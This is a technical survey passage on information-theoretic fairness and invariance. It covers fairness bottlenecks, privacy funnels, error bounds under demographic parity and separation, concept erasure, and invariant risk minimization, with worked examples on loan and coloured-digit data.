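I(X;T) = I(T;S) + I(T;Y|S) + I(X;T|S,Y)

The problem penalises the first and third parts and rewards the second. It is therefore equivalent to minimising

I(X;T) − β I(T;Y|S)

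with β above 1 and, for once, in its 1999 position. Only the condition on S distinguishes this from the original bottleneck. In the running example, T = V scores 1 − 0.147β and T = S + V scores 1.5 − 0.147β, so V is better at every β. In the original objective V is never optimal, and with a weighted penalty a slightly leaky encoder always beats it.

The trainable version changes one detail of Alemi and colleagues' network, which is that the predictor of Y receives S as well as T. The same paper treats the privacy funnel in the same way. The 2014 funnel trades I(T;S) against I(X;T), and in weighted form it minimises

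I(T;S) − w I(X;T) = (1 − w) I(T;S) − w I(X;T|S)

If w exceeds 1, the first term rewards leakage. The conditional privacy funnel rewards only I(X;T|S), so leakage counts against T whatever the weight.

*FUNCK* (Machado de Freitas and Geiger, 2022) groups these objectives into one family and adds one that rewards both reconstruction and prediction. The last column shows what happens to the ink colour in the running example.

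| Objective | Penalises | Rewards | Ink colour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottleneck (1999) | All information about X | Information about Y | Dropped |
| Side information (2002) and Moyer and colleagues | All information about X, and S a second time | Information about Y | Dropped |
| Privacy funnel (2014) | S | All information about X | Kept |
| Conditional privacy funnel | S | What T adds about X to S | Kept |
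| Conditional fairness bottleneck | S, and anything about X beyond S and Y | What T adds about Y to S | Dropped |
| The member added in 2022 | S | What T adds about X to S, and about Y to S | Kept |

Machado de Freitas and Geiger trained over 6,000 models on four data sets of census, credit and criminal records. Most of the learned representations T leaked substantial information about the protected feature S. The conditional fairness bottleneck produced the least discriminatory predictions on most of the data sets. Representations trained with objectives aimed at fair classification consistently leaked less about S than those trained with objectives that have "privacy" in their name. Machado de Freitas and Geiger don't find this surprising, because a privacy funnel is designed to keep information about the input X in T, and a long list of personal details usually reveals more about S than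 a single label does. Giving T more coordinates also tended to increase the leakage without much gain in accuracy.

They also found that Moyer's objective differs from its trainable form. The decoder is included only to estimate leakage, but in practice it pushes T towards describing the whole input, as the funnels do.

Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues had reported better figures for their funnel. On Adult, a random forest recovered sex with an accuracy of 0.60 to 0.64 from their representation, compared with 0.81 to 0.95 from that of the fair autoencoder. But always guessing "man" gives 0.67, so the random forest did worse than a constant guess and is a poor test of what the representation reveals. Their estimates of I(T;S) were also much lower, at 0.01 to 0.08 against 0.28 to 0.44, but they came from a neural estimator that gives only a lower bound.

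Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues suggest that the fair autoencoder leaks information about S because its encoder takes S as an input and can copy it into T. That may be what happened here, but access to S can also help an encoder remove it. In the earlier example with savings correlated with sex, perfect privacy was possible only for an encoder that used S to cancel the correlation.

Machado de Freitas and Geiger call it debatable whether giving S to the other networks guarantees an invariant T. With S supplied, the encoder doesn't need to keep it in T, but training must also favor removing it. Without the I(X;T) term, T = X and T = V get the same score in the conditional fairness bottleneck. To show that T is invariant without that term, one would have to show that training compresses on its own, which is the disputed claim of 2017.

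The conditional reward can also produce a T that predicts Y poorly when S is missing at the time of use. Machado de Freitas and Geiger compare two problems that minimise leakage subject to the same limit on prediction loss, one with a predictor that sees S and one without. The first allows every encoder that the second allows, and more, so its lowest leakage is never higher than the second's. But the T it finds may predict Y only in combination with S, like the T from the earlier encoder that records whether S and V agree.

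They suggest giving the trained predictor the value S = ½ for everyone. This consistently reduced the gap between groups, while accuracy stayed about the same. In the running example, a predictor halfway between the sexes on the log-odds scale predicts a 25% or 75% chance of repaying when T = V, close to the correct 30% and 70%. If T records only agreement, it predicts 50% for everyone. Whether the remedy works therefore depends on which of these two equally good solutions training finds.

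### Methods from 2025 and 2026

Recent work has extended these objectives to new kinds of data, and some of it estimates leakage differently. *Learning Fair Graph Representations with Multi-View Information Bottleneck* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) applies the conditional fairness bottleneck to graphs, where each case is a node linked to others, such as a member of a social network. A person's friends can reveal S even if the person's own profile doesn't, so the method encodes three views separately: the profiles, the links, and the profiles after averaging over each person's neighbourhood. Each view has its own compression term, the predictor receives S during training, and a further term makes the three representations of the same person similar.

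On one social network, the method cut the gap between groups in the share of positive predictions to 0.7 percentage points, from 4.2 with an ordinary graph network, while accuracy fell from 68.5% to 66.2%. Both the condition on S and the compression matter. The gap on a set of bail records grew by over 30% when the condition was removed, and the gap on the social network nearly quadrupled when compression was removed. The second result fits the argument that giving S to the predictor removes S from T only if something also makes T shorter.

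Some of the gains may be less useful than they look. On a graph version of the German credit data, the gap fell from 34 points to 0.4, with an accuracy of 70.2%. But about 70% of the people in that data have good credit, so a model that approved everyone would have nearly the same accuracy and no gap. Liu and colleagues also judge fairness by gaps in predictions, and the clustering method on Adult showed that these can be small while T still contains information about S.

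*FairEnc* (Elhabebe, El-Baz and Liu, 2026) estimates mutual information differently. Its model learns from eye scans paired with clinical notes and is meant to detect glaucoma without depending on race, gender, ethnicity or language. It learns a dictionary of 64 vectors and describes each scan by 64 weights, which add up to 1 and reflect how close the scan's representation is to each vector. The model averages these weights over a batch, and over each group within the batch, then calculates mutual information directly from the resulting distributions. Adversaries for all four attributes add a second penalty. For the notes, a language model writes versions with the demographic details removed or randomised, and training makes the text encoder treat these versions alike.

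The dictionary avoids a separate decoder, but it doesn't give an upper bound on the information T carries about S. A scan's weights are computed from T, so by the data processing inequality they can't carry more information about S than T does, and the penalty misses differences too fine for the 64 vectors to represent. The estimate is also noisy because a batch has only 32 scans. If only one comes from a particular group, that group's distribution is just that scan's weights, and the calculation shows a dependence on S even where none exists.

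On the data it was trained on, the method improved both fairness and detection. The gap in positive predictions between racial groups fell from 9.7 percentage points with the original model to 3.2, and the chance of ranking a patient with glaucoma above one without it rose from 68% to 74%. On scans from Egypt, made with a different type of camera, Elhabebe and colleagues report that it still had the smallest gaps of all the methods compared, but several others detected glaucoma better.

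*FairContrast* (Tayebi, Yazdani-Jahromi and colleagues, 2025) uses contrastive learning instead of a leakage term. Contrastive learning trains an encoder to give similar representations to chosen pairs of cases and different ones to other cases. When high income is the favourable outcome, the method pairs each high-income man with a random high-income woman, which rewards the encoder for ignoring sex in those pairs. It pairs everyone else with someone of the same income and sex. These pairs don't reward ignoring sex, and Tayebi and colleagues intend them to preserve what is specific to each subgroup. The method aims at equal treatment among people with the favourable outcome, so T may still reveal the sex of everyone else.

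## What invariance costs, and which kind to ask for

A sufficient T must contain at least I(S;Y) of information about S. So when S helps to predict Y, an invariant T always loses some information about Y, even if the training method removes S perfectly. The running example shows how large this loss is.

### The best invariant representation of the loan data

In the example, the chance of repayment is 0.1 + 0.4S + 0.4V. If T is invariant, half the applicants in every codeword have S = 1, so S adds 0.2 to the average chance in each. This leaves

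P(Y = 1|t) = 0.3 + 0.4 × (the share of applicants in codeword t who have savings)

which lies between 0.3 and 0.7. Even at those extremes, h(0.3) = 0.881 bits of uncertainty about Y remain. This is why the linear program of Zhong and colleagues gave a limit of 0.119 bits, which T = V reaches. Without the constraint the limit is 0.266 bits, so invariance costs 0.147 bits, or 55% of what the application says about repayment.

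The constraint lowers the whole bottleneck curve. The original curve starts at the origin with a slope of 0.32 and approaches 0.266 bits when T keeps 1.5 bits of the input. The invariant curve starts with half that slope and ends at 0.119 bits when T keeps 1 bit. β must now exceed 6.25, up from 3.125, for a useful T to beat a constant.

Accuracy doesn't show any of this, because guessing from V alone is right 70% of the time, as often as guessing from the whole application, X. But a lender who approves only applicants with at least an 80% chance of repaying could approve a quarter of all applicants using X and none using V.

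### A floor on the two groups' errors

In other cases accuracy has to fall. If T is invariant, any prediction made from T alone is positive equally often in both groups, a property known as demographic parity or statistical parity. Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, proved that for such predictions

error rate in group 0 + error rate in group 1 ≥ |P(Y = 1|S = 0) − P(Y = 1|S = 1)|

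The right-hand side is the difference between the groups' base rates. To see why the bound holds, suppose the predictor predicts "yes" for a share r of each group. In a group with base rate b, its error rate is at least |b − r|, because the share of "yes" predictions differs from the share of positives by that much. The two groups' error rates therefore add up to at least |b₀ − r| + |b₁ − r|, which is at least |b₀ − b₁| for any r.

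In the running example the base rates are 0.3 and 0.7, so the two groups' error rates must add up to at least 0.4. Guessing from V is wrong for 30% of each group, for a total of 0.6. The best guess from all of X has the same total, so label noise sets the error rate here and the theorem's bound has no effect.

The theorem gives both groups' error rates equal weight, whatever the groups' sizes. At least one group must have an error rate of half the difference in base rates or more, and if that group is a small minority, its errors may barely affect the overall error rate. When parity is only approximate, the lower bound on the sum of the two error rates falls by the remaining gap between the groups' rates of positive predictions.

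Zhao and Gordon also trained networks on the Adult census data, with an adversary trained to predict sex from the last hidden layer. In this data, 31.0% of men and 11.3% of women earn over $50,000, so under exact parity the error rates for men and women must add up to at least 19.7%.

| Weight on the adversary | Overall error | Sum of the groups' errors | Gap in positive predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
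| None | 15.7% | 27.5% | 18.9 points |
| 1 | 16.2% | 28.6% | 11.3 points |
| 5 | 16.6% | 29.5% | 3.2 points |
| 50 | 20.1% | 36.0% | 2.8 points |

The results are consistent with the theorem, but they don't test it, because the errors already added up to more than 19.7% with no adversary. A weight of 5 removed over four fifths of the parity gap and added 0.9 points to the overall error. Raising the weight from 5 to 50 added another 3.5 points of error and barely reduced the gap.

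However, the same paper also proves that invariance brings the groups' error rates closer together if the labels have little noise and nearly the same decision rule is best for both groups. On Adult, the difference stayed at about 11 points at every weight, which suggests that these conditions did not hold.

### Accuracy and invariance together

Zhao and colleagues measured the cost in bits. They assume that X determines both Y and S, each with two values. The most that an invariant T can say about the target is then

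H(Y) − Δ × H(S)

where Δ is the difference in base rates. To see how an encoder can reach this, suppose a longer loan application determined exactly who repays, with the base rates still at 30% and 70%. The encoder could sort applicants into three codewords:

| Codeword | Share of each group | S = 0 | S = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 30% | All repay | All repay |
| Middle | 40% | None repay | All repay |
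| Low | 30% | None repay | None repay |

To fill the middle codeword, the encoder picks at random among the applicants with S = 0 who default and those with S = 1 who repay. Each codeword receives the same share of each group, so T is invariant. Repayment is uncertain only in the middle codeword, where repayment and default are equally likely, so T carries 1 − 0.4 = 0.6 bits about Y, matching the formula. Approving the high and middle codewords is wrong for 40% of the S = 0 group and nobody in the S = 1 group, so the two error rates sum to 0.4, which is Zhao and Gordon's lower bound.

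The factor H(S) makes the information lost to invariance look small when one group is small. If only 1% of applicants had S = 1, invariance would lose 0.03 bits of information about the target. Zhao and colleagues explain that a classifier can then achieve invariance by making its errors on the smaller group. In the table, nearly everyone in the middle codeword would be a defaulter with S = 0, so the best guess there would be "default". That guess would be wrong for 40% of the applicants with S = 1, which is only 0.4% of all applicants.

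According to a footnote in their paper, Δ × H(S) is still an additional loss when the labels are noisy. This can't be true in general. In the original running example, Δ × H(S) would be 0.4 bits, but there are only 0.266 bits to lose, and the true loss is 0.147 bits.

In the noiseless case, they also use the two extreme points to check whether a given representation is wasteful. With the longer application, an invariant T can have 0.6 bits about Y with no leakage, and a sufficient T can have 1 bit with a leakage of 0.119. Choosing between the two encoders at random and recording the choice can reach any point on the line between them. A representation with 0.8 bits about Y and a leakage of 0.1 is therefore not optimal, because an equal mixture has the same information about Y and leaks only 0.06.

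When Y and S are continuous, Zhao and colleagues obtain the exact frontier under certain conditions, measuring variance explained instead of bits. Let ρ be the correlation between Y and S, taken as positive, and let T explain at most a share α of the variance of S, with α no larger than ρ². The share of the variance of Y that T can explain is then at most

[√((1 − ρ²)(1 − α)) + ρ√α]²

With ρ = 0.4, the bound is 84% at α = 0, 91% at α = 1% and 100% at α = 16%. An encoder can reach it if Y and S are linear functions of jointly Gaussian features of X. However, α = 0 can be weaker than invariance, because it requires only that the average of S be the same for every t. If S has more than two values, its spread could still vary with T.

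The frontier is steepest at α = 0, so removing the last trace of S loses the most information about the target per bit removed. The encoder that sometimes replaces V with "unclear" showed similar behavior in the running example.

### Separation

Separation, I(T;S|Y) = 0, allows T to carry information about S as long as the label accounts for all of it. The invariant encoder T = V doesn't satisfy separation, because I(V;S|Y) = 0.028 bits. Suppose the lender approves everyone with savings and no one else. Half of each group gets a loan, but among applicants who would repay, 83% of those with S = 0 get one and 64% of those with S = 1 do. Repayment is more common when S = 1, so a larger share of that group's repayers have no savings.

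An encoder that satisfies separation has to treat the two groups differently:

- If S = 0, applicants without savings get T = 0, and those with savings get T = 1 with probability 0.84.
- If S = 1, applicants with savings get T = 1, and those without get it with probability 0.16.

The table compares approving everyone with savings to approving everyone with T = 1 under this encoder. Each cell gives the figure for S = 0, then for S = 1.

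| | Invariant (T = V) | Separated |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | 50%, 50% | 42%, 58% |
| Approved, among those who would repay | 83%, 64% | 70%, 70% |
| Approved, among those who would default | 36%, 17% | 30%, 30% |
| Repay, among those approved | 50%, 90% | 50%, 84% |
| Correct decisions | 70%, 70% | 70%, 70% |

The separated encoder leaks 0.019 bits about sex and carries 0.119 bits about repayment, the same amount as V. No encoder that satisfies separation can carry more information about repayment. Such an encoder must identify repayers equally well in both groups, so at any given rate of approving defaulters, it can approve repayers no more often than is possible in the group whose applications are less informative. The encoder also needs S as an input, because if T depended on savings alone, only a constant T would satisfy separation.

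In the noisy example, both constraints remove the same amount of information about Y. In the noiseless version, invariance removes 0.4 bits and separation removes none, because T = Y satisfies separation.

### Who argues for which

The main argument for separation is that it is compatible with perfect prediction. Xu (2026), in *Separation-Utility Pareto Frontier*, adopts separation for cases where base rates differ, because it rules out differences in error rates that the true outcome doesn't justify. Zhao and Gordon warn that demographic parity may "cripple the utility" of a predictor. They attribute separation, which they call equalized odds, to Hardt and colleagues.

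The argument depends on the label being right. If Y records the opinions of biased loan officers, T = Y satisfies separation and repeats the bias. Monnier, George and colleagues (2026), in *MIFair*, write that losing some accuracy on the training data is "acceptable, or even desirable" when that data is biased. Invariance is defined without Y, so errors in the label can't make an unfair T pass. It also suits someone who shares a representation without knowing what others will use it for. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) gives the example of a company that distributes data and wants to protect the gender or race of the people who produced it. A T that satisfies only separation would still let a recipient learn something about S.

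Some people would object to both columns of the table because approved applicants with S = 1 repay far more often than those with S = 0, which could mean that the lender holds the S = 1 group to a higher standard. Predictive rate parity requires these repayment rates to be equal. *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations* (2019) cites Alexandra Chouldechova's 2017 proof that no yes-or-no classifier can satisfy both this and equalized odds when base rates differ, unless it makes no errors. In the running example, T = S + V satisfies predictive rate parity for predicted probabilities, since a score of 0.5 or 0.9 indicates the same probability for both sexes, but it leaks half a bit of information about sex.

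The choice therefore depends on questions we can't answer from the distribution of X, Y and S, such as why the base rates differ and whether the lender should act on the difference. Monnier and colleagues give one formula that covers several of these criteria by measuring each as the mutual information between S and some function of the predictions and labels. Their procedure still begins with a person choosing the sensitive attributes and the criterion, because they think no universal rule captures fairness.

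### The frontier for separation

Xu's frontier gives the largest I(T;Y) for each permitted value of I(T;S|Y), where T is the output of a predictor that may read S. He proves that this frontier is concave if predictors can be mixed at random, and that mixing two is enough to get arbitrarily close to any point on it. Each further equal reduction in I(T;S|Y) therefore lowers the largest I(T;Y) by at least as much as the one before.

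Xu also gives conditions under which separation unavoidably limits how well a predictor can do. Suppose the features other than S carry no information about S beyond what Y does, and every combination of group and label can occur. The best predictor that satisfies separation then performs the same as the best one that ignores S, and any better predictor must violate separation. The running example fails the first condition, because V carries those 0.028 bits of extra information about S. The limit of 0.119 bits happens to equal I(V;Y) anyway, but V violates separation. Xu accepts that the first condition need not hold exactly in real data, and suggests using a predictor without S as a reference point rather than assuming it satisfies separation.

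For training, he estimates I(T;S|Y) by averaging the predicted probabilities within each combination of group and label. The estimate from plain counts tends to be slightly too high, by about 1/n nats for n cases when all three variables are binary, while an adversary's estimate tends to be too low. The method works because the output takes only a few values, so it can't verify the invariance of a hidden layer with hundreds of continuous coordinates.

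On a set of 45,000 bank records, the measured frontier was nearly flat until the violation became very small, then dropped steeply. On face photographs, several competing methods seemed to do well once their scores were converted to yes-or-no decisions, but the scores still carried information about S beyond the label. Anyone who receives the scores can use that information, so a designer should test the output that people will see.

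### Erasing a concept without a target

Concept erasure starts from a finished representation, such as a language model's vectors for a set of texts, and removes one feature while keeping as much of the rest as possible. Here, X is the finished vectors and T is the edited ones. There is no target Y, so the problem is the privacy funnel with leakage set to zero.

*Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* starts with the funnel's limit for an invariant T, I(X;T) ≤ H(X|S). T reaches this bound when T and S together determine X. The paper assumes a finite set of vectors, each of which occurs in only one group, so X determines S. If the groups have the same list of within-group probabilities, ignoring order, the eraser can pair each vector in one group with an equally probable vector in the other and give both the same code.

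When the lists differ, the bound is out of reach only for encoders without randomness. The paper states this without that restriction, and it searches for good random encoders rather than ones that reach the bound. When X determines S, a random encoder with enough codewords always reaches the bound. This follows from the functional representation lemma, an existing result that Zamani, Changizi and colleagues (2025) use in *Information-Theoretic Fairness with A Bounded Statistical Parity Constraint*.

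The earlier example with correlated savings shows how. Let X consist of sex S and savings V, where 40% of applicants with S = 0 and 80% of those with S = 1 have savings. Without randomness, the only invariant T is a constant. But the three-codeword method also works here. It gives 40% of each group the high codeword (all with savings), 40% the middle one (savings only if S = 1) and 20% the low one (no savings). Anyone who knows S and the codeword can work out V, so T keeps all of H(X|S) = 0.846 bits while leaking nothing about sex.

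Reaching the bound doesn't make T useful for a particular task. Suppose a record contains only S and whether the person repaid, with base rates of 30% and 70%. Consider two invariant encoders:

| Encoder | Bits kept about the record | Bits about repayment |
|---|---|---|
| High, middle and low codewords, as above | 0.881 | 0.6 |
| One codeword for repayers with S = 0 and defaulters with S = 1, another for everyone else | 0.881 | 0 |

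Both reach the bound, and the second doesn't even need randomness, but half the people in each of its codewords repaid.

In *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026), Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham train an autoencoder whose decoder receives T and S, and they penalize dependence between T and S. They prove that if the decoder reconstructs X perfectly and T is independent of S, no other deterministic invariant T keeps more of X. Their theorem assumes that X combines S with a hidden factor independent of S, and that no two combinations give the same X. These assumptions imply that the groups' probabilities match, except possibly in their order, as in the 2025 paper. The useless encoder in the table meets all these conditions. The theorem describes an ideal solution but does not guarantee that training will find it.

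The experiments were more encouraging than that example. Simai and colleagues erased gender from language-model vectors of short biographies, then predicted each person's profession. They report a better trade-off than competing methods, including some that used the professions during erasure. The same decoder can also convert a vector from one group to the other when given T and a different value of S. In a simulation where the hidden factor depended slightly on S, both erasure and conversion were only slightly worse.

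Saillenfest (2026), in *MUtE*, extends the 2025 result to continuous vectors. The probabilities no longer have to match, because smooth one-to-one maps can turn each group's distribution into the same standard Gaussian. The eraser must choose the map using only X, and Saillenfest's theory assumes that S can be predicted perfectly from X. Where the groups overlap, the predictor is imperfect and sends some vectors through the wrong map. He shows that this error keeps each group's distribution from exactly reaching the Gaussian, but he still expects the groups to end up close enough together that S is hard to predict.

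Saillenfest also suggests how to choose among the infinitely many erasers that are equally good by the information measure. Each eraser implies a way to convert a vector from one group to the other, by finding the vector in the other group that gets the same code. He favours erasers for which this conversion is mostly a shift along the line between the groups' centres, because language models often represent a concept as a direction. This helps to avoid arbitrary pairings like the one in the table, provided the concept is close to a shift.

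### Allowing a small leak

Sometimes exact invariance leaves nothing useful, so a designer may prefer a limit on leakage, I(T;S) ≤ ε. Zamani, Changizi and colleagues add a limit r on I(X;T) and prove that

I(T;Y) ≤ H(Y|S) + ε and I(T;Y) ≤ H(Y|X) + r

They also construct encoders that reach the first bound when Y determines S and r is large enough. These encoders may read S and Y as well as X, so the results are hard to apply to a lender, who doesn't yet know the outcome of a new application. Someone who publishes old loan records does have the outcomes. In the running example, an encoder that reads S and the actual outcome could use the three codewords to carry 0.6 bits about repayment with no leakage, compared with 0.119 bits for one that reads only the application.

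Zamani, Özgür and Skoglund (2025), in *On Information Theoretic Fairness With A Bounded Point-Wise Statistical Parity Constraint*, study encoders whose only input is X. They let any single codeword shift the probabilities of S by at most ε. They assume that X and S have the same number of values and that exact invariance would make T useless. When ε is small, the problem reduces to finding the largest singular value of a matrix, and the information about Y grows in proportion to ε².

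For example, the lender who deletes the column for sex keeps only savings, which are correlated with sex, so no invariant T is useful. If savings are also the target, and a codeword may move the chance that S = 1 from 50% to 45% or 55% (ε = 0.1), T can carry 0.044 bits about savings while leaking 0.007 bits about sex. Doubling the permitted shift roughly quadruples both, so T still carries about six times as much information about savings as about sex. With the sex column available, the encoder could have kept much more information about savings and leaked nothing.

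*An Information Geometric Approach to Fairness with Equalized Odds Constraint* (2025), by the same three authors, also allows a small leak but requires exact separation. It assumes that X is related to S only through Y. Under that assumption, every T computed from X, including X itself, satisfies separation, so the separation constraint excludes nothing and only the limits on leakage and compression matter. The loan data doesn't meet this assumption, because savings still carry 0.028 bits about sex once the label is known.

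## Invariance across environments, from 2019

A designer must be able to name a protected feature to penalise it, but may know only that some patterns in the training data won't hold in new data. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, give the example of a network that learns to tell cows from camels. Most of the cows stand on green pasture and most of the camels in deserts, so the network learns to recognise landscapes and fails on a cow on a beach. Their method uses data from several environments, such as different countries, in which the link between animal and landscape varies in strength, and it doesn't need labels for the landscape. It looks for a representation T for which the same predictor works best in every environment.

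Their test problem uses coloured digits. Let D be 1 for the digits 5 to 9 and 0 for the digits 0 to 4. The label Y is D, flipped 25% of the time. The colour C is Y, flipped 20% of the time in the first training environment, 10% in the second and 90% in the test environment. C = 1 means red, and C = 0 means green. If both values of D are equally common, the chances are:

| | Environment 1 | Environment 2 | Test |
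|---|---|---|---|
| Y = 1, given a high digit | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Y = 1, given red | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.1 |

In the pooled training data, colour matches the label 85% of the time and carries 0.390 bits about it, while D carries 0.189 bits. Colour and D are each one bit long, so the original bottleneck scores T = C above T = D at every β. Ordinary training, which minimises the average loss on the pooled data, also relies on colour. It gave 87.4% accuracy in training but 17.1% in the test environment, where predicting the label from D would be right 75% of the time.

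### Invariant representations and invariant predictors

Let E be the environment. Treating E as a protected feature would mean requiring I(T;E) = 0. In this example, T = C meets that requirement exactly, because half the digits are red in every environment. Requiring p(y|t) to stay the same does rule out colour, because the relationship between colour and Y changes across environments. Lopez-Paz (2026), in *Against All Likelihood*, writes this condition as Y being independent of E given T, or I(Y;E|T) = 0. The first condition gives an invariant representation, whose distribution is the same in every environment, while the second gives an invariant predictor, which gives the same prediction for each value of T in every environment.

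Setting T = D gives an invariant predictor, and would do so even if high digits made up 50% of one environment and 90% of another. But D would then carry information about E, so a penalty on I(T;E) would push the encoder to discard D.

Arjovsky and colleagues warn against matching distributions for this reason. Suppose half the labels are 1 in one environment and 90% are 1 in another. By Zhao and Gordon's bound, the two error rates of a predictor that uses a T with matched distributions add up to at least 40%, so one that is perfect in the first environment can be right at most 60% of the time in the second. (Arjovsky and colleagues put the limit at 20%, which is too low.)

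They also suggest using groups of people as environments to promote fairness. When the environments are the two sexes, the condition amounts to predictive rate parity. In the loan example, T = S + V satisfies it and T = V doesn't, although of the two only S + V reveals information about sex. T = S also satisfies it, because the definition compares only values of T that occur in both environments, and here there are none. A stable predictor therefore doesn't guarantee privacy, and the condition can favour a representation that reveals S over one that hides it.

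### How the method works

Invariant risk minimization minimises the total loss over the training environments, on the condition that a single classifier on top of T is optimal in each environment. Checking this condition requires solving a separate optimisation problem per environment, so Arjovsky and colleagues use an approximation, IRMv1. It multiplies the network's score by a number w, fixed at 1, and measures how fast the loss in each environment would change if w moved. The rate is zero if 1 is the best multiplier for that environment. The penalty added to the total loss is λ times the sum of the squared rates.

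For a predictor that uses only colour, the best score on the pooled data is the log-odds ln(0.85/0.15) = 1.73 for red and −1.73 for green. The best multiplier would be 0.80 in the first environment, where this score is overconfident, and 1.27 in the second. At a multiplier of 1, the loss therefore changes with the multiplier at rates of 0.087 and −0.087, respectively. For a predictor that uses only D, the best score is ±1.10 and the best multiplier is 1 in both environments, so there is no penalty.

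But the colour predictor has a lower loss, so D has the lower total only when λ exceeds about 19. If colour matched the label 84% and 86% of the time instead of 80% and 90%, λ would have to exceed about 460. A similar theorem in *Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation* (2025) shows that when the training environments are similar, the IRMv1 penalty can stay small for a predictor that uses spurious features, and then become large in the test environment.

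On the coloured digits, IRMv1 reached 70.8% accuracy in training and 66.9% in the test environment. A network given only greyscale images reached 73.0% there. For linear problems, Arjovsky and colleagues proved that a predictor that is invariant across the training environments is invariant across all environments, provided the training environments are numerous and varied enough. The proof requires more environments as the dimension of the data grows, and they could not extend it to nonlinear networks.

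### When the stable features determine the label

Colour helps in this example because it carries information about the noise in the label. For many real labels, the background carries no such information. Someone labelling photographs of animals looks at the animal, so its shape determines the label and the background adds nothing. In *Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Ahuja, Caballero and colleagues (2021) call the stable features fully informative when they contain all the information X has about Y, which makes them sufficient for Y.

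Such a case arises when there is no label noise, so that Y = D, and C matches D 90% of the time in one environment and 80% in another. Any T that determines D also determines Y in every environment, so p(y|t) can't vary between environments, whatever else T contains. T = (D, C) therefore passes the invariance test, and adding more environments wouldn't change that.

This can cause errors when test data differ from the training data. For example, a linear classifier might give D a weight of 1 and C a weight of 0.9, and predict 1 when the total is at least 0.95. It is right for all four combinations of digit and colour, so it is optimal in every training environment. But if C measures how red the ink is, and the test images are twice as red as any in training, a low digit with C = 2 scores 1.8 and is wrongly classified as high. A classifier that gave colour no weight would classify it correctly.

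Compression can distinguish the two classifiers. When D and C match 90% of the time, T = (D, C) holds 1.469 bits and T = D holds 1 bit. T = C also holds 1 bit, but it makes errors. D alone is therefore the shortest choice that makes no errors.

Here the spurious feature adds no information about the target beyond what the stable features provide, so compression drops it, while the invariance condition allows it. The opposite happened in the loan example, where compression kept S and removing it required a condition that explicitly referred to S.

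But a representation that drops colour can still reveal information about it, just as the postcode still predicted sex when the column for sex was ignored. In the first environment, T = D carries 0.531 bits about colour. The method controls which features the predictor uses but doesn't limit what someone else could infer from T.

Compression alone isn't enough either, since with noisy labels it favours colour. Some problems need both conditions. Suppose the colour follows the noisy label, as in the original test, and each image also has a border whose shade follows D more reliably in some environments than in others. The invariance condition rules out colour but allows T = (D, border), because the border adds no information about Y once D is known, and compression then removes the border.

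Ahuja and colleagues therefore choose, from the invariant predictors whose average loss is below a threshold, the one whose output has the lowest entropy. As in Strouse and Schwab's version of the bottleneck, entropy replaces I(X;T). For training, Ahuja and colleagues add a penalty on the variance of T to the IRMv1 loss. Variance sets an upper limit on entropy, since a Gaussian has the most entropy of any distribution with a given variance. But it is a crude proxy, because dividing every output by ten cuts the variance a hundredfold without removing any information. Their theory rules out such rescaling by putting a lower limit on the size of the weights.

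### The proof and its assumptions

The proof for the fully informative case assumes, for contradiction, that the best predictor gives some weight to the spurious features. In training, these features equal a linear function of the stable features plus independent, zero-mean noise. The predictor's score is therefore the sum of a part that depends only on the stable features and a weighted noise term.

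The predictor classifies as well as possible in every training environment, so it must give the right answer for every value the noise can take. When the right answer is 1, the score stays at or above zero even when the noise lowers it, so the first part alone is also at or above zero. The same argument works for 0. Dropping the noise therefore changes no classification. The sum of two independent, bounded quantities that both vary always has more entropy than either one, so dropping the noise also lowers the entropy, and the original predictor can't have been the best.

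The argument needs a good deal:

- A linear rule on the stable features produces the label, and any label noise is independent of the features and equally common in every environment.
- X is an invertible linear mixture of the stable and spurious features.
- The stable features are bounded, and a gap separates the two classes.
- In new environments, the stable features stay within the range seen in training. The spurious ones may take any value.
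- In training, the spurious features have the linear form described above.

Ahuja and colleagues prove that no deterministic algorithm can guarantee success without the fourth assumption. If there is a gap between the classes, more than one boundary can fit the training data perfectly, and these boundaries classify some points in the gap differently. The last assumption is more restrictive than it looks. Even the two-bit example of digit and colour violates it, because the noise in C depends on D. In that example, the conclusion follows from comparing the entropies directly.

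In this case the proof doesn't use the invariance condition, and compression with ordinary training also succeeds. The theorem's other half covers linear regression with partly informative features, where the invariance condition alone gives the result. The reason to combine compression and the invariance condition is that a designer usually doesn't know which case applies.

### Experiments

Ahuja and colleagues compared the four combinations on two versions of the coloured digits and two sets of photographs. They adapted the version without label noise from one in *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* (2020). This version has ten classes, each with its own colour, but the colours are random at test time. The figures are accuracy in the test environment.

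| | Ordinary | With compression | With invariance | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, no label noise | 60.3% | 71.8% | 61.5% | 71.8% |
| Digits, noisy labels | 16.8% | 50.2% | 67.0% | 67.7% |
| Wildlife cameras, new location | 49.8% | 56.4% | 54.6% | 54.1% |
| Objects on coloured backgrounds | 22.7% | 31.7% | 18.5% | 25.1% |

The results in both digit rows fit the theory. Compression helps when the digit determines the label, and the invariance condition helps when the labels are noisy. With noisy labels, compression scored 50.2%, about what guessing would give. In the first row, compression still falls far short of the 99% reached by a network trained on digits with random colours. On the photographs, adding the invariance penalty to compression made the results worse.

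The second row has a more serious problem. Ahuja and colleagues chose the penalty weights using data from the test environment, as Arjovsky and colleagues had done. Anyone with that data could see directly that colour is unreliable there. When Ahuja and colleagues chose the weights using only the training environments, all four methods scored between 16% and 19%.

Combining invariance with compression gave unreliable results on a simulated version of the cow and camel problem. With three training environments, the error was 42% for ordinary training, 45% with invariance alone, and zero with compression, with or without invariance. With six environments, the error was still only 2% with compression alone, but it rose to 43% with both. The theorem describes the exact optimum, which training with two penalties apparently didn't find.

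### Objections to invariant risk minimization

Some of the criticism concerns the objective itself. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (2020) analysed classification and concluded that the method should often be expected to do no better than ordinary training. Under mild conditions, a predictor that uses only unstable features can satisfy the constraint and have a lower loss than the best invariant predictor, so the method selects it. The survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) reports that the method can't generalise to new environments unless it has trained on more environments than the spurious features have dimensions. Two environments are enough for a single colour, but the background of a photograph has many dimensions and so requires many more.

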